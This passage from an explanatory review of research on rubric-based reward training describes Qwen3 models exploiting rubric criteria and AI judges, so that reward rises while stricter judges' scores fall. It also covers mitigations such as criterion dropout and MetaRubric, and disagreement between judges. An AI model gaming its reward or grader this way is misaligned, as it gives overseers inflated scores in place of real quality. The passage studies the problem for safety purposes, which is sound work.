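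They tested Qwen3 models of three sizes, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge during training and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check the results. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model (8 billion parameters).

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric, best score during training | 31.2% | 67.5% |
| Full rubric, average late in training | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About half the criteria dropped, average late in training | 30.1% | 57.4% |

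Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary training at its best point would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, although finding that point takes repeated checks by an expensive judge. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than using the unchanged rubric (27.0% in medicine). Yang and colleagues suggest that it concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit. Their stronger judge also used a rubric, so the study can show that dropout reduces scoring errors but not that it makes up for missing criteria.

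Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes all three parts of the reward. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports that content with evidence, and only the lowest score counts. Unsupported claims anywhere in an answer cap its total score. Between stages of training, the method also rewrites vague criteria and shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria that the model keeps failing.

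Training with MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO training. PubMedQA's biomedical questions have a fixed answer of yes, no or maybe, so this result doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. But other training algorithms closed most of the gap without MetaRubric. With Qwen3-8B, ordinary GRPO reached 70.0%, the other algorithms 76.2% to 76.6%, and MetaRubric 76.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

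Fan and Yoon then retrained a smaller model from the start with the finished rubric. Its accuracy score on the hardest HealthBench questions was 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8, while the full method had reached 13.0. The benefit seems to have come from correcting the rubric as the model's faults changed, which suggests that it would be hard to write a final rubric that stays safe under training.

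### Small models, machine-written rubrics and AI judges

The models in these experiments were small, mostly between 2 and 8 billion parameters. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical training with models of 14 and 32 billion, the share of new credits that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had with the smaller model. They didn't repeat the rubric-free comparison at those sizes. A much more capable model might meet the critical criteria more often and rely less on easy points, but it might also be better at finding weaknesses in the rubric.

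AI models wrote most of the training rubrics, and experts might have included more penalties, as some did in PRBench. But judges can still mark badly against criteria that experts wrote. When Fan and Yoon trained a model on HealthBench's physician-written criteria with two inexpensive judges, the reward rose while a stricter panel's scores fell.

The judges who worked without rubrics weren't neutral either. Mahmoud and colleagues told them to rate conciseness, to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one, and to give the five attribute ratings before the overall rating. These instructions may be sensible, but they favour the original model's short answers.

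Two judges can also reach opposite conclusions. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna compared answers from the original model and the one trained on the weighted sum. Among science answers where each reached a clear decision, DeepSeek preferred the original in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%. DeepSeek apparently rated the extra completeness as worth the length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. In medicine both preferred the original model (65.7% and 93.6%), so that result is more trustworthy. On the physicians' criteria, DeepSeek agreed with individual physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but it did worst on complex answers (0.45 against 0.57).

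Practising experts did not compare the answers from before and after training in any of these experiments, and their verdict is hard to predict. The lawyers in JudgmentBench tended to choose longer answers, so doctors might like the trained models' long replies more than the AI judges did, at least on a quick reading.
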